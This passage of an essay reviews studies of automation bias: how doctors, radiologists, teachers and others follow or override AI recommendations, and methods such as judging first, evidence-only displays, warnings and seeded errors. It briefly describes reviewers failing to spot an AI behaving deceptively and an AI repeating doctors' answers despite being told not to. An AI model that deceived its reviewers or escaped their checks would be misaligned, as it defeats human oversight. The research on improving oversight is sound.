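One cause they give is algorithm aversion, people's tendency to reject advice from an algorithm that they would accept from a person. They say about three quarters of studies on the subject find this aversion, even when people know the algorithm is more accurate, and that it is strongest among highly trained experts. Other studies find that people prefer an algorithm's advice.

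A reviewer who rejects a recommendation because a machine made it ignores the evidence in the case as much as Jonas does when he accepts one. This algorithm aversion can look like independence because the reviewer often disagrees with the machine.

A reviewer can also give a machine too little weight in one respect and too much in another. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites a 2023 experiment by Agarwal and colleagues in which AI predictions failed to improve radiologists' average performance. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight, but also treated them as independent of what they had seen themselves.

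### The 32,501 scans

The most encouraging evidence on overrides comes from the radiology study that the World Economic Forum cited, which again involved an Aidoc tool, at Northwell Health, a hospital network in New York. The trade magazine RT reports that the radiologists and the tool agreed on 97.8 per cent of 32,501 scans. Expert chest radiologists settled the disagreements and found the original radiologist right in 88.7 per cent of them.

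The researchers had given different figures earlier, at a radiology conference. Carey (2024), in *Clinical utility study confirms need for strong AI oversight*, reported that they described 708 disagreements among the same number of scans. The experts had sided with the radiologist in 545 and with the tool in 163.

| | Utrecht | Northwell, conference | Northwell, published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists saw the tool's output | No | Yes | Yes |
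| Disagreements | 95 of 3,316 | 708 of 32,501 | About 2.2% of 32,501 |
| Radiologist right | 25 | 545 (77%) | 88.7% |
| Tool right | 69 | 163 (23%) | 11.3% |

(The Utrecht error counts add up to 94, one short of the number of disagreements.)

Between the conference and publication, the number of disagreements in which the tool was judged correct fell by about half, from 163 to roughly 80. The number of clots that only the tool found fell even more. At the conference it was about 94, or 3 per cent of 3,137 positive scans. In the published study, radiologists who had seen the tool's output caught 99.2 per cent of clots, so they missed only about 26. Neither news report explains the difference. The experts may have reviewed some cases again, or the researchers may have corrected how they classified the original reports.

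Letting the radiologist overrule the tool prevented more errors than it caused, about 380 more by the conference figures and about 550 more by the published ones.

But this doesn't show that the radiologists' judgement was independent, because they could see the tool's output when they wrote their reports. The experts reviewed only disagreements, so if the tool missed a clot and the radiologist went along with it, they didn't review the scan. The 88.7 per cent therefore shows how good the radiologists' overrides were, but not how many of the tool's errors they accepted.

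Seeing the output may even have raised the radiologists' success rate in disagreements. The Utrecht radiologists worked without the tool and were wrong in nearly three quarters of their disagreements with it, mostly because they had missed small clots. If they had seen its alerts, they would probably have looked again and accepted many of them, and the tool would have been wrong in a larger share of the remaining disagreements. A high success rate in disagreements can therefore mean that radiologists are learning from the tool, which is good for patients but is the opposite of judging without it. Clots were also about twice as common in the Utrecht scans, which could also explain some of the difference between the hospitals.

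### How good an override has to be

If all errors are equally bad, a reviewer's overrides improve yes-or-no decisions only when the machine is wrong in more than half of the cases overridden. This is harder to achieve than it sounds, because an accurate machine offers few errors to catch and many right answers to spoil. The condition is:

share of the machine's errors overridden ÷ share of its right answers overridden > machine's accuracy ÷ machine's error rate

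Software that is right 95 per cent of the time gives 19 right answers for every error, so Nadia's overrides help only if she is more than 19 times as likely to override an error as a right answer. She would override 90 per cent of errors and 10 per cent of right answers, a ratof only 9, so her overrides would do harm. They would help if the software were right 85 per cent of the time, because the threshold would be below 6. At 99 per cent accuracy, the threshold is 99. A reviewer whose overrides help this year may therefore do harm after an update makes the software more accurate, even if she is as good at the job as before.

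The threshold changes when one kind of error is worse than the other. If missing a clot is ten times as bad as a false alarm, a radiologist should override "no clot" whenever the chance that the tool is wrong exceeds one in eleven. The radiologist should override "clot" only when that chance exceeds ten in eleven.

A reviewer rarely knows these chances for a single case, but some circumstances make it likely that an override will pass. The best reason to override is a "broken leg", a well-established fact that the machine didn't use and whose effect is obvious. An error in the machine's data is an equally good reason if correcting it would change the answer. If the machine was never tested on similar cases, the reason for deferring no longer applies, but that doesn't show that the reviewer is right, and a reviewer who has no experience of such cases either should ask for help. If the reviewer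 objects to the values behind a recommendation, such as how severely to treat young people, the machine's accuracy doesn't settle the matter, but the reviewer needs the authority to make that choice.

Without any of these, the reviewer needs a record of successful overrides on similar cases with the current version of the machine. Otherwise it is usually better to note the disagreement and let the recommendation stand. Seniority is a poor substitute for such a record, since the bail judges who beat the algorithm had about as many years of experience as those who did worse.

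## How well experts judge when the machine is wrong

A reviewer is useful mainly when the machine is wrong, and organisations tend to assume that experts will catch more of its errors than novices will. Researchers have tested this by giving professionals, mostly doctors, advice that the researchers knew to be wrong.

### From cockpits to mammograms

Research on automation bias began in aviation. In the 1990s, the psychologists Linda Skitka and Kathleen Mosier studied people using automated aids on simulated flights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* summarises this line of work as showing that people overlooked problems the systems failed to flag and also acted on wrong advice. *Black Box Warning*, an article about language models in infectious-disease medicine, quotes Skitka and colleagues' explanation that automated cues seem to make people less likely to "put forth the cognitive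 effort to seek out other diagnostic information".

In 2012, Goddard and colleagues reviewed studies of computer advice, many of them medical. Wrong advice raised the risk of a wrong decision by about a quarter, so a doctor who would otherwise make 20 mistakes in 100 cases would make about 25. (*Stuck on Suggestions*, by Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), credits this figure to a later review by Lyell and Coiera.) A stricter measure counts only cases in which someone gave up a right answer after seeing wrong advice. In the review's medical studies, this happened 6 to 11 per cent of the time.

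Dratsch and colleagues (2023) found a much larger effect in mammography. They asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and give each the standard score for how suspicious it looked. The radiologists saw a suggested score that they believed came from a new AI product. It was always right on the first ten mammograms, to establish trust, and wrong on 12 of the other 40. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, gives the results by experience:

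| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the AI's suggestion was wrong, the most experienced radiologists read the mammogram correctly more than twice as often as the least experienced, but they still misread more than half. The table compares these results with readings where the AI was right, not with readings done without AI. Some of the drop in accuracy therefore comes from losing good advice, and any errors the radiologists would have made on their own are also attributed to the AI.

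### Doctors with a faulty chatbot

The same difficulty affects a randomised trial by Qazi and colleagues, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. In the summer of 2025, 44 doctors in Pakistan each had 75 minutes to diagnose six patients from written descriptions. All had taken a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. They could consult ChatGPT's recommendations as well as their usual reference sources. For half the doctors, the researchers had deliberately put errors into the recommendations for three of the six patients.

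Assessors scored the doctors' diagnoses and reasoning without knowing which group each doctor was in. Doctors offered sound advice averaged 84.9 per cent and those offered the faulty version averaged 73.3 per cent, a difference of 14 points after statistical adjustment. The first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5 per cent of cases in the first group and 76.1 per cent in the second. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* adds that about 70 per cent of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT. Since some doctors never saw the errors, and three of the six recommendations contained none, the effect of reading a wrong recommendation was probably larger than 14 points.

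Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu replied that this is the ordinary effect of bad information, not automation bias. They argued that people would also have done worse after reading a textbook with the same errors, and that nobody would attribute this to a bias towards textbooks.

The trial can't settle the dispute. To show that doctors trusted a machine too readily, it would need another group who received the same errors from a colleague. It would also need a group with no advice to show how much harm the errors did, because the 14-point gap includes whatever the sound advice added to the other group's score. Qazi and colleagues can fairly reply that their doctors had the patient's details, other sources to consult and recent training in how chatbots go wrong. If the doctors followed advice that those details contradicted, that fits the usual definition of automation bias, even if a colleague would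 have misled them just as badly.

Doctors may be equally credulous about all advice, or they may be less careful when it comes from a machine. The difference doesn't matter to the patient, but it may affect the hospital's remedy. In the first case, the hospital mainly needs more accurate advice. In the second, it could also change how doctors receive the machine's advice.

### The same mistake from a colleague

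An experiment with Greek schoolteachers included the comparison that the ChatGPT trial lacked. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, showed 1,339 teachers a student's exercise with a mark of 5 out of 10 and asked what mark it deserved. They randomly told some teachers that a colleague had given the mark and others that an AI had. The mark was always wrong. In the harsh version, four of the student's five answers were correct and the fair mark was 8. In the lenient version, only one was correct and the fair mark was 2. The teachers had a list of which answers were right, so they needed hardly any expertise to see that the mark was wrong.

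When the mark was too harsh, teachers who thought it came from a colleague ended up an average of 1.4 points from the fair mark, and those who thought it came from an AI ended up 1.6 points from it. After adjustment for differences between the teachers, the gap was 0.3 points, or 22 per cent of the colleague group's figure. When the mark was too lenient, its supposed source made no reliable difference.

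This is good evidence that the label "AI" can itself make experts less willing to correct a mistake, since nothing else differed. But the effect is small next to the 1.4 points by which teachers missed the fair mark when they thought the suggested mark came from a colleague. No group marked the exercise without a suggestion, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the 1.4 points came from the suggested 5 and how much from teachers' own ideas of fair marking. The result is still somewhat reassuring for Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu, because the bias specific to machines appeared in only one direction and added about a fifth to an error that was already there.

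Goulas and colleagues think the effect appears only with harsh marks because harshness makes an AI look competent. In their statistical analysis, teachers' beliefs about the marker's ability account for most of the effect. But teachers rated the human marker as more able than the AI in both versions, which is hard to reconcile with that explanation. They also gave these ratings after choosing a mark, so some may have been justifying their choice.

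### Learning from the patients

A reviewer who at first trusts a bad system might still discover that it is bad by seeing the outcomes. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) gave doctors that chance in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*. In the first experiment, 105 doctors with an average of 13 years' experience treated 60 imaginary patients with an invented disease. An AI had supposedly classified half the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and the other half as less sensitive. For each patient, the doctor decided whether to give the drug and then saw whether the patient recovered.

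The classification made no difference to how well the drug worked. In both groups, 70 per cent of patients recovered with the drug and 20 per cent without it. But the doctors gave the drug to 89 per cent of the "highly sensitive" patients and only 56 per cent of the others. When they were asked afterwards to rate how well it worked from 0 to 100, they gave it 69.5 for the "highly sensitive" patients and 51 for the others, though the right answer was 50 for both.

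In the second experiment, with 118 doctors, the drug did nothing, and 70 per cent of patients recovered whether they took it or not. The doctors still gave it to 78 per cent of the "highly sensitive" patients and 37 per cent of the others. They rated its effectiveness at 67.6 and 47.2 for the two groups respectively, although the correct rating was now zero.

The doctors misjudged the drug partly because following the classification left them with lopsided evidence. In the first experiment, the average doctor left only about three of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients untreated, too few to show how such patients fare without the drug. But lopsided evidence can't fully explain the error. In the second experiment, the average doctor treated about 11 of the 30 "low sensitivity" patients and left 19 untreated. The treated and untreated patients recovered equally often, yet the doctors still rated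 the drug as nearly half effective.

Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that the doctors may have been deferring sensibly rather than showing a bias towards the AI. Doctors learn to follow established classifications unless they have a strong reason not to, and these doctors had no medical knowledge of the disease that could have given them one. Nobody told them whether the AI had been tested, and most people would assume that it had. The doctors' ratings of the AI's reliability and their attitudes to AI in general also didn't predict how often they gave the drug.

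Internet volunteers had made the same mistakes in an earlier study by the same team. Among other differences, that study did not describe the classification as the work of an AI, which suggests that a wrong label can mislead people even when it isn't attributed to an AI. Deference is also harder to defend for the effectiveness ratings than for the treatment decisions, because a doctor can reasonably follow a protocol and still notice that the drug isn't working.

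### Why people follow wrong advice

Psychologists offer several explanations, and the evidence for them varies in quality. One is anchoring, in which a figure people see early pulls their own estimate towards it. Rosbach and colleagues studied this with 28 pathology experts, most of whom had more than 15 years' experience. The experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, then did so again at least two weeks later with a real AI system's estimate on the screen. In their second estimates, they gave nearly equal weight to their own first estimate (0.55) and the AI's (0.44). The AI's weight rose from 0.41 to 0.48 when they had only ten seconds per image.

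Blending two estimates is often sensible, and here it reduced the average error from about 14 percentage points to 12. But experts still moved towards the AI's figure when it was poor, though less far, which is a stronger sign of anchoring. Rosbach and colleagues also counted how often the AI led experts to the wrong side of a 25 per cent threshold, the minimum that one kind of genetic test needs. In 38 of 560 assessments, an expert moved from the right side to the wrong side in agreement with the AI, and in 29 an expert moved from wrong to right. Some of the 38 might have changed anyway, because people who estimate cells by eye don't give exactly the same answer twice.

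A more direct test is to vary whether people make a judgement before or after seeing the AI's answer. In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) asked 153 primary care doctors to diagnose skin diseases from photographs. Some gave a diagnosis before seeing the AI's, while others saw the AI's first. Among doctors who received a written explanation from a language model, the share who were right only when the AI was right was 19 percentage points higher if they saw the AI's answer first. That fits anchoring, but the experiment had eight versions, so each group had only about 19 doctors. Overall, final accuracy was about the same whichever came first.

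The second explanation is that people save effort. The best support comes from a data-labelling experiment described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, in which 2,784 participants corrected fewer wrong AI suggestions when each correction took extra work. The participants weren't reviewing anything of consequence, but the researchers varied the effort on purpose, so it probably caused the difference.

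Working faster with AI doesn't always mean checking its output less well. Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025), in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, timed nine radiologists looking for aneurysms (bulges in blood vessels) on brain scans. With AI, the average reading took 136 seconds instead of 179. False alarms from the AI didn't sway the most experienced radiologists, even though they saved about as much time as the moderately experienced ones.

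A third explanation is that people lose confidence in their own judgement. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, trainee radiologists read mammograms, saw an AI's assessment and explained any changes they then made. When they changed the score, some said the AI had pointed out something they had missed, and others said they trusted the AI more than their first judgement. When they changed only their confidence, the main reason they gave was trust in the AI.

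These are people's own accounts of their reasons, and the pathology results complicate them. The pathologists felt more confident with the AI than without it (3.6 against 3.3 on a five-point scale). Those who had been surer of their own first estimates relied on the AI slightly less, while those who felt surer with its help relied on it more. So people may lose some faith in their first answer and still feel surer of the final one. The study found only correlations, so it doesn't establish which caused which.

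Some experts follow advice they don't believe. Two of the nine radiologists in the aneurysm study said the legal risk would make them feel compelled to order a follow-up for anything the AI had flagged, even if they doubted there was an aneurysm. The AI can therefore affect a patient's treatment even when the radiologist judges the scan independently.

### Does experience help?

The World Economic Forum article about the bank manager in Kuala Lumpur says that seniority does not protect against automation bias. The mammogram results only partly support this, since the most experienced radiologists did best but still failed more than half the time.

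The results of the aneurysm study are more favourable to experienced readers. Each radiologist read 20 scans with and without AI, at least four weeks apart, and the AI raised a false alarm on half of the scans. Without the AI, the three least experienced readers were certain that there was no aneurysm in 19 of their 30 readings of the false-alarm scans. With the AI, they were certain in only 7. The three moderately experienced readers went from 18 to 14, which could be chance, and the three most experienced stayed at 19. The comparison with unaided reading avoids the main weakness of the mammogram study, but three people per group is very few.

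The least experienced readers also gained the most from the AI. They found 69 per cent of the real aneurysms alone and all of them with its help. A hospital that kept the software from trainees because it misleads them would miss many aneurysms.

Xu and colleagues found that wrong AI advice barely changed the primary care doctors' accuracy. Members of the public who were trying to tell melanoma from harmless moles did 15 to 21 points worse with wrong AI advice than they had alone. This difference is not strong evidence that expertise protects people from wrong advice, because the doctors had a much harder task. Without the AI, they put the right diagnosis first only 11.5 per cent of the time, so wrong advice could not lower their accuracy much.

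To make a fairer comparison, the researchers gave 320 medical students the doctors' task, and a larger share of the students than of the doctors were right only when the AI was right. But this measure is also flawed, because each person saw only two or three images on which the AI was wrong. A doctor who ignored the AI entirely, and was right about one time in nine, would usually get all of these wrong and so be counted as deferring to it. The doctors may have resisted the AI better than the students, or they may have known more dermatology. The lead author, Xu, favours a mixture of the two in Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, arguing that an expert can check the AI's explanation against existing knowledge, while a less experienced person may treat the explanation as part of the evidence.

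In the other studies, experience made less difference. The Greek teachers had taught for about 20 years on average, and the effect of the AI label didn't vary significantly with experience. The effect was clearest among teachers who were under 51, had postgraduate degrees or felt confident with technology, though some of these differences could be due to chance. The doctors in the invented-disease study also had long careers, and they made the same mistakes as internet volunteers.

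The results make more sense if reviewers resist wrong advice because they have practised the particular judgement the machine gets wrong. A neuroradiologist has seen thousands of harmless loops in blood vessels that look like aneurysms, but no doctor has seen an invented disease, and a teacher needs no special skill to count four correct answers out of five. This would also explain why researchers could infer so little from the years of experience of the radiologists and bail judges discussed earlier. Within each group, everyone did the same job but may have learned different things from it. No study has tested the idea directly by giving the same experts wrong advice on both familiar and unfamiliar cases.

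Experience can also make people reject good advice. The pathologists' reliance on the AI, measured on a scale from 0 to 1, fell by 0.06 with each step up in experience (under 5 years, 5–10 years and so on). Relying less on the AI protected them when it was wrong, but the AI improved estimates on average. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) cites research by Jussupow and colleagues in which experienced radiologists were more likely to ignore correct AI advice, especially when it contradicted their first diagnosis, while novices were more likely to follow wrong advice.

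Professional training may have a similar effect even before people have much experience. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at the US military academy at West Point with the general public on a task in which AI advice could contradict their first answer. The cadets switched to a wrong answer in 3.9 per cent of trials and the public in 9.0 per cent. Both groups more often made the opposite mistake of rejecting correct advice, which would be missed by measuring only how often they followed bad advice.

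### What the experiments leave out

The tools in these experiments were wrong more often than real tools usually are. The mammogram suggestions were wrong on 12 of the 40 cases after the first ten, half of one group's ChatGPT recommendations contained errors, and every mark the teachers saw was wrong. Researchers need many errors to measure their effect on a few dozen busy doctors. But a radiologist who sees a false suggestion every few minutes may become suspicious, while one who has seen the tool get hundreds of scans right may stop checking. This difference could make the experiments understate how often experts follow wrong advice.

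The experiments could overstate it in another respect, because they withhold much of what experts normally rely on. The skin doctors had a photograph but no medical history and no patient to examine. The doctors asked about the invented disease had only a label and a result. At work, a doctor who doubts a recommendation can order another test or ask a colleague, just as a loan officer can look for the severance agreement.

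Motivation also matters. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found that many experiments showing automation bias had used online workers, who earned more by finishing quickly and had no stake in the task. Studies of experts doing tasks that matched their real work found much weaker evidence of the bias, or none. But experts in a study still know that no patient will suffer, and they have no patients waiting. Rosbach and colleagues note that a ten-second countdown may not resemble the pressure of a heavy caseload.

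The problem appears in records of actual care as well as in the laboratory. *Black Box Warning* describes a study of heart tracings that a computer had wrongly read as atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the wrong reading in a quarter of cases, and in 10 per cent of cases the patient received unnecessary drugs to control heart rhythm or thin the blood. These clinicians caught errors far more often than the radiologists did with the mammograms, though reading a heart tracing is a different skill.

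In *Over-Relying on Reliance*, Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues (2025) argue that researchers have focused too much on whether clinicians trust the AI, accept its advice and do well on the task the AI was built for. These measures often fail to show when the AI is useful to a clinician. For example, a doctor might reject an AI's diagnosis but order a useful test because of it, and a count of accepted recommendations would record only the rejection.

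Most of these experiments also gave people a wrong answer to accept or reject, so they provide little evidence about errors of omission. Many of the radiologists in the aneurysm study assumed that the software's makers had tuned it to catch nearly everything, and showed little concern about aneurysms it might miss.

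## Methods for keeping a reviewer's judgement independent

Experience only partly protects reviewers from a machine's errors, so researchers have also tried changing how reviewers work. Oskar normally sees the recommendation before he opens the file. The bank could have him write down his own verdict before seeing it, show him only the evidence, or test him with planted mistakes. Trials of the first two methods have had mixed results, and the case for planted mistakes rests mostly on argument.

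### Judging first

Recording a judgement before seeing the AI's is a form of cognitive forcing, a term for any procedure that makes reviewers think before accepting a recommendation. The idea comes from medicine, where many wrong diagnoses result from biased reasoning by doctors who know enough to get the answer right. Hospitals tried checklists, "diagnostic time-outs" and asking doctors to explicitly rule out an alternative diagnosis.

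In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) applied the idea to AI advice. They showed photographs of meals to 199 online workers in the United States and asked them to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and replace it with something similar in flavour. A simulated AI offered suggestions, but in a quarter of the meals it failed to recognise the right ingredient.

Three versions of the task used cognitive forcing. In one, people answered first and could revise their answer after seeing the AI's. In another, they waited 30 seconds for the AI's suggestion, and in a third, they saw it only if they clicked a button. Other participants either saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately or had no AI.

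| Share who picked the right ingredient | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| On all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Forcing more than tripled the share of people who got the ingredient right when the AI was wrong, though they still did far worse than people who had no AI. Overall accuracy hardly changed, which implies that accuracy on the meals where the AI was right fell from roughly 72 to 67 per cent, nearly cancelling the gain.

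The three forcing versions worked about equally well, so the experiment supports making people think, and having them judge before they see the AI's recommendation is one way to do that. People found these versions more complex. They also tended to handle the AI's mistakes better with the versions they liked and trusted less, so a company that chooses software by staff preference may pick a less effective one. People who enjoy hard thinking gained more than others on the complete answer, but both groups got better at spotting the right ingredient.

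Later results are less encouraging. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on manipulative chatbots, cites a study in which 373 people judged whether psychiatric patients were likely to be violent. Three kinds of cognitive forcing failed to reduce the bias from the AI's recommendations, particularly among people who don't much enjoy effortful thinking.

### An AI that stopped working

The most direct test of judging first comes from *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026), in which 48 participants used an AI that gradually broke down. Participants classified each of 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. The researchers call them physicians, but 18 (37.5 per cent) were final-year medical students, 19 were doctors still in training and only 11 were experienced.

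Everyone learned at the start that the AI had scored 96 per cent in validation tests. It then got nine of the first ten recordings right, six of the next ten, five of the third ten and none of the last ten. For the last ten, the researchers also paired each sound with a picture of a different recording, as a further clue that something was wrong.

Half the participants saw the AI's answer before they heard the recording. The other half listened, gave an answer and rated their confidence before they saw the AI's answer. They could then listen again and change their own answer.

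Across both groups, accuracy fell from 81 per cent in the first block to 58 per cent in the last. In that last block, those who judged first got 52 per cent right, about chance level, and those who saw the AI's answer first got 65 per cent.

The trial therefore gives no support to judging first as a defence against a failing machine. It is weaker evidence that judging first does harm. With 24 people in each group and scores that varied widely, a gap that large in one block would arise by chance a little under one time in ten. (The groups' scores did follow significantly different paths over the four blocks.)

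Participants who judged first often started with the right answer and then gave it up. Their first answers stayed about as accurate throughout, while their final answers got worse. Their confidence in their first answers still fell, and it did so sooner than their trust in the AI. Only six of the 48 mentioned afterwards that the AI had become less reliable, and only 18 reported it when the researchers asked directly about changes in the system.

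People can abandon a correct answer like this without being careless. Suppose a doctor classifies 80 per cent of heart sounds correctly, believes the AI is right 96 per cent of the time, and assumes that their errors are unrelated. When they disagree, either the AI is right and the doctor wrong, or the reverse:

odds that the AI is right = (0.96 × 0.20) ÷ (0.04 × 0.80) = 6 to 1

A doctor who believes the AI is right 96 per cent of the time should switch to its answer. But if the AI is actually right only half the time, the same calculation gives odds of 4 to 1 in the doctor's favour, and the doctor's mistake is to keep believing the 96 per cent figure.

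The doctors' own first answers contained evidence that the AI was not 96 per cent accurate. A doctor who is right on eight recordings in ten would expect to disagree with a 96 per cent accurate AI on about two in ten. If the AI is always wrong, the doctor disagrees with it on eight in ten, because they disagree whenever the doctor is right. But a doctor who takes each disagreement as a sign of personal error will lose confidence and never count the disagreements.

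In *Is following AI advice “anchoring bias”?*, a blog post about a different experiment, Collins distinguishes two reasons people may end up agreeing with an AI. They may start from its answer and adjust too little, or they may defer to it unless they see a clear reason not to. Judging a case before seeing the AI's answer prevents the first, because there is no answer to start from, but people can still defer afterwards.

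Judging first therefore makes the first verdict procedurally independent, but the final one may not be. If a bank lets Oskar revise his verdict and keeps only the revised version, it loses his independent opinion. If it stores the first verdict, someone else can send disagreements to adjudication or notice if they suddenly become four times as common. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that hospitals and developers may be better placed than busy doctors to spot a malfunction because they can monitor many cases at once, but their trial didn't test such an arrangement.

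### Consulting the AI first or second

A trial with a better AI also found little advantage in judging first. Everett, Bunning and colleagues, in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), asked 70 American doctors to diagnose up to six patients in an hour from written descriptions. The doctors used a version of OpenAI's GPT-4 instructed to compare its own analysis with theirs and comment on the differences.

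Doctors who consulted the AI first scored 85 per cent and those who consulted it second scored 82 per cent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The second group had scored 75 per cent with ordinary reference sources before they saw the AI's analysis. On the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient, doctors who consulted the AI first scored about 9 points higher.

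Since the AI alone scored about as well as either group or better, this trial mostly measured how readily doctors took good advice. It contained no planted errors, so it can't show whether judging first would have protected the doctors from bad advice. The second group's revisions raised their scores on the final diagnosis and next steps in 52 cases but lowered them in 12.

The trial also found that when doctors judged first and pasted their answers into the chat with the patient's details, the AI tended to repeat those answers. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48 per cent of the time when the doctor had gone first, and 3 per cent of the time when the AI had gone first. Telling the AI to disregard the doctor's answers didn't always work. A hospital that wants two independent opinions should withhold the doctor's answer from the AI, as well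 as the AI's answer from the doctor.

The average case took 688 seconds when the doctor judged first and 631 when the AI did, a difference that could be due to chance. After the researchers excluded six doctors who hadn't followed the procedure, the difference was 92 seconds, or about 15 per cent, and statistically significant.

Some radiologists want a first reading without AI to be routine. *AI can mislead radiologists* (2026), an article on the radiology news site AuntMinnieEurope, reports a proposal that readers should also document their judgement before seeing the AI's output, and that teachers should use disagreements between the two in training. This record would be useful even if judging first did not improve diagnosis, because it would show which errors were the reader's and which were the AI's.

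### Showing evidence without a verdict

A system can also help the reviewer without recommending anything. For the man with the severance pay, the screen would show the empty income field and the agreement three pages later, but no red light. This gives procedural independence because there is no recommendation to see, and it should encourage evidence responsiveness because the reviewer has only the evidence to rely on.

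Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested this at Google DeepMind in *Human-AI Complementarity*. Participants checked whether AI-written sentences were factually accurate. A second AI searched the web, chose quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. This second AI was right on 87.7 per cent of 1,918 sentences, while people working alone were right on 75.1 per cent.

The researchers ran the checking AI 50 times on each sentence and used the share of runs that agreed as a measure of its confidence. They then focused on the 280 sentences where confidence was 62 per cent or less. People working alone did better than the AI on these sentences, so they had something to add. Different groups saw different parts of the AI's work.

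| What people saw | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, with reasoning and a verdict | 86% | Significantly lower than with nothing |

Search results and quotations helped when the AI was right and did no detectable harm when it was wrong. None of the other eight kinds of help did both. The AI's reasoning and verdict were the most useful kind of help when they were right but among the most harmful when wrong, so they gave no significant benefit overall.

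In a larger follow-up, several people checked each of the 280 sentences with the quotations, and the researchers took the majority answer. Combining these answers with the AI's verdicts on all the other sentences was 91.3 per cent accurate, more accurate than the AI alone.

The benefit disappeared with practice. When the researchers returned to the same pool of participants, who had done more checking by then, individual accuracy without help had risen to 82.7 per cent. Quotations no longer made a measurable difference, and the full output with verdict and confidence score now made people less accurate than they were alone. An organisation that used this method with trainees would need to test it again once they had learned the job.

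The AI still chooses which quotations people see. The quotations were verbatim, which is safer than a summary, but people won't see the severance agreement if the search doesn't find it. Jain and colleagues measured accuracy, so their results don't show whether people who rely on an AI's search start to miss the same things it does.

Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tested a partial safeguard in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*. For questions on which OpenAI's GPT-5-mini had low confidence, people saw its two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. Their accuracy rose from 28.4 to 38.3 per cent, just above the AI's 37.7. But the gain was 17.4 points on questions the AI got right, and a statistically unreliable 5.3 points on those it got wrong. People tended to fix on the first answer and discount the second, even when the second was correct, so it seems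 that showing two answers can influence people much as showing one does.

The same researchers also had the AI break a question into sub-questions and gave people the ones for which its confidence was low. This helped with questions about long texts but made no difference to people's accuracy at detecting deception by an AI. Given a suspicious conversation about gardening, the model produced sub-questions about gardening and none about whether the AI in the conversation was behaving suspiciously, which was what people were supposed to find out. A reviewer who answers only the questions an AI chooses may judge each one independently and still fail to detect the problem.

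### When research makes people surer of a mistake

Giving reviewers more time with the evidence may not help them judge independently once they know the machine's answer. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) paid 106 freelancers to answer 48 difficult questions each, on law, surgery and the invented language Lojban. The freelancers saw GPT-4's answer to each question, knowing that its answers were right "most of the time, but not all of the time", and then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online.

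After their research, the freelancers were more confident in GPT-4's answer, including when it was wrong. The researchers suggest that people let any fact that supported part of the answer raise their confidence in all of it. Half the freelancers also had a list of AI-written questions to guide their research, and they did no better than the other half.

GPT-4 answered 75 per cent of the questions correctly. The freelancers, who saw its answers, averaged 73 to 74 per cent, and their scores varied little, as one would expect if most of them were following it. A separate group of ten people who never saw GPT-4's answers also averaged 73 per cent, but their scores ranged from 50 to nearly 90, and the best two beat all 106 of the others. Ten people are too few for firm conclusions, and the researchers didn't assign them at random. Still, people who copy a machine and people who work alone can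 get the same average, and those who work alone are much more likely to notice something the machine missed.

In another experiment by Recchia and colleagues, 192 people discussed questions with a chatbot, and half of them first read AI-written arguments for both possible answers. Those who had read both sides were more accurate when the chatbot was wrong, but the difference in overall accuracy (73 against 69 per cent) wasn't statistically reliable. Jain and colleagues found that showing people opposing arguments about each sentence neither helped nor harmed. *Judicial Protocols in Diagnostic AI*, by Fregosi, Natali and Cabitza, proposes a medical version in which software would use contrasting explanations to give clinicians points to consider instead of instructions.

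### Warnings and other nudges

A nudge changes how a system presents a choice without removing any option or adding a step. A bank might add "This recommendation may be wrong" beneath the red light. Nudges are appealing largely because they cost almost nothing.

Warnings helped somewhat in the invented-disease experiments by Vicente and Matute, but other results are weaker. Some of the people choosing ingredients saw the AI's confidence level whenever it was unsure, and they did no better than those who saw only its explanation. Jain and colleagues warned participants in several places that the AI's evidence could mislead them and that its verdict could be wrong, but those who saw the verdict with its reasoning still relied on it too much.

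A general warning tells the reviewer nothing about the case in front of them. Jonas might respond by overriding 40 files at random instead of 20, which would make the bank's decisions worse. A nudge protects evidence responsiveness only if it prompts the reviewer to recheck the file, for example by pointing out that the software has no income figure for this customer.

Nudges can also push people towards a machine. The 96 per cent figure that participants in the heart-sound study read at the start accurately described published test results, but it probably made the failing AI harder for them to doubt. A running figure from recently checked cases, such as "wrong on 5 of the last 10", would have given them the information they needed.

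### Seeded errors

An organisation can plant errors among the real recommendations to test whether its own reviewers are checking, which the other methods don't show. Ghanem uses the share of these errors that reviewers catch, tracked over time, as a sign of whether they are still alert.

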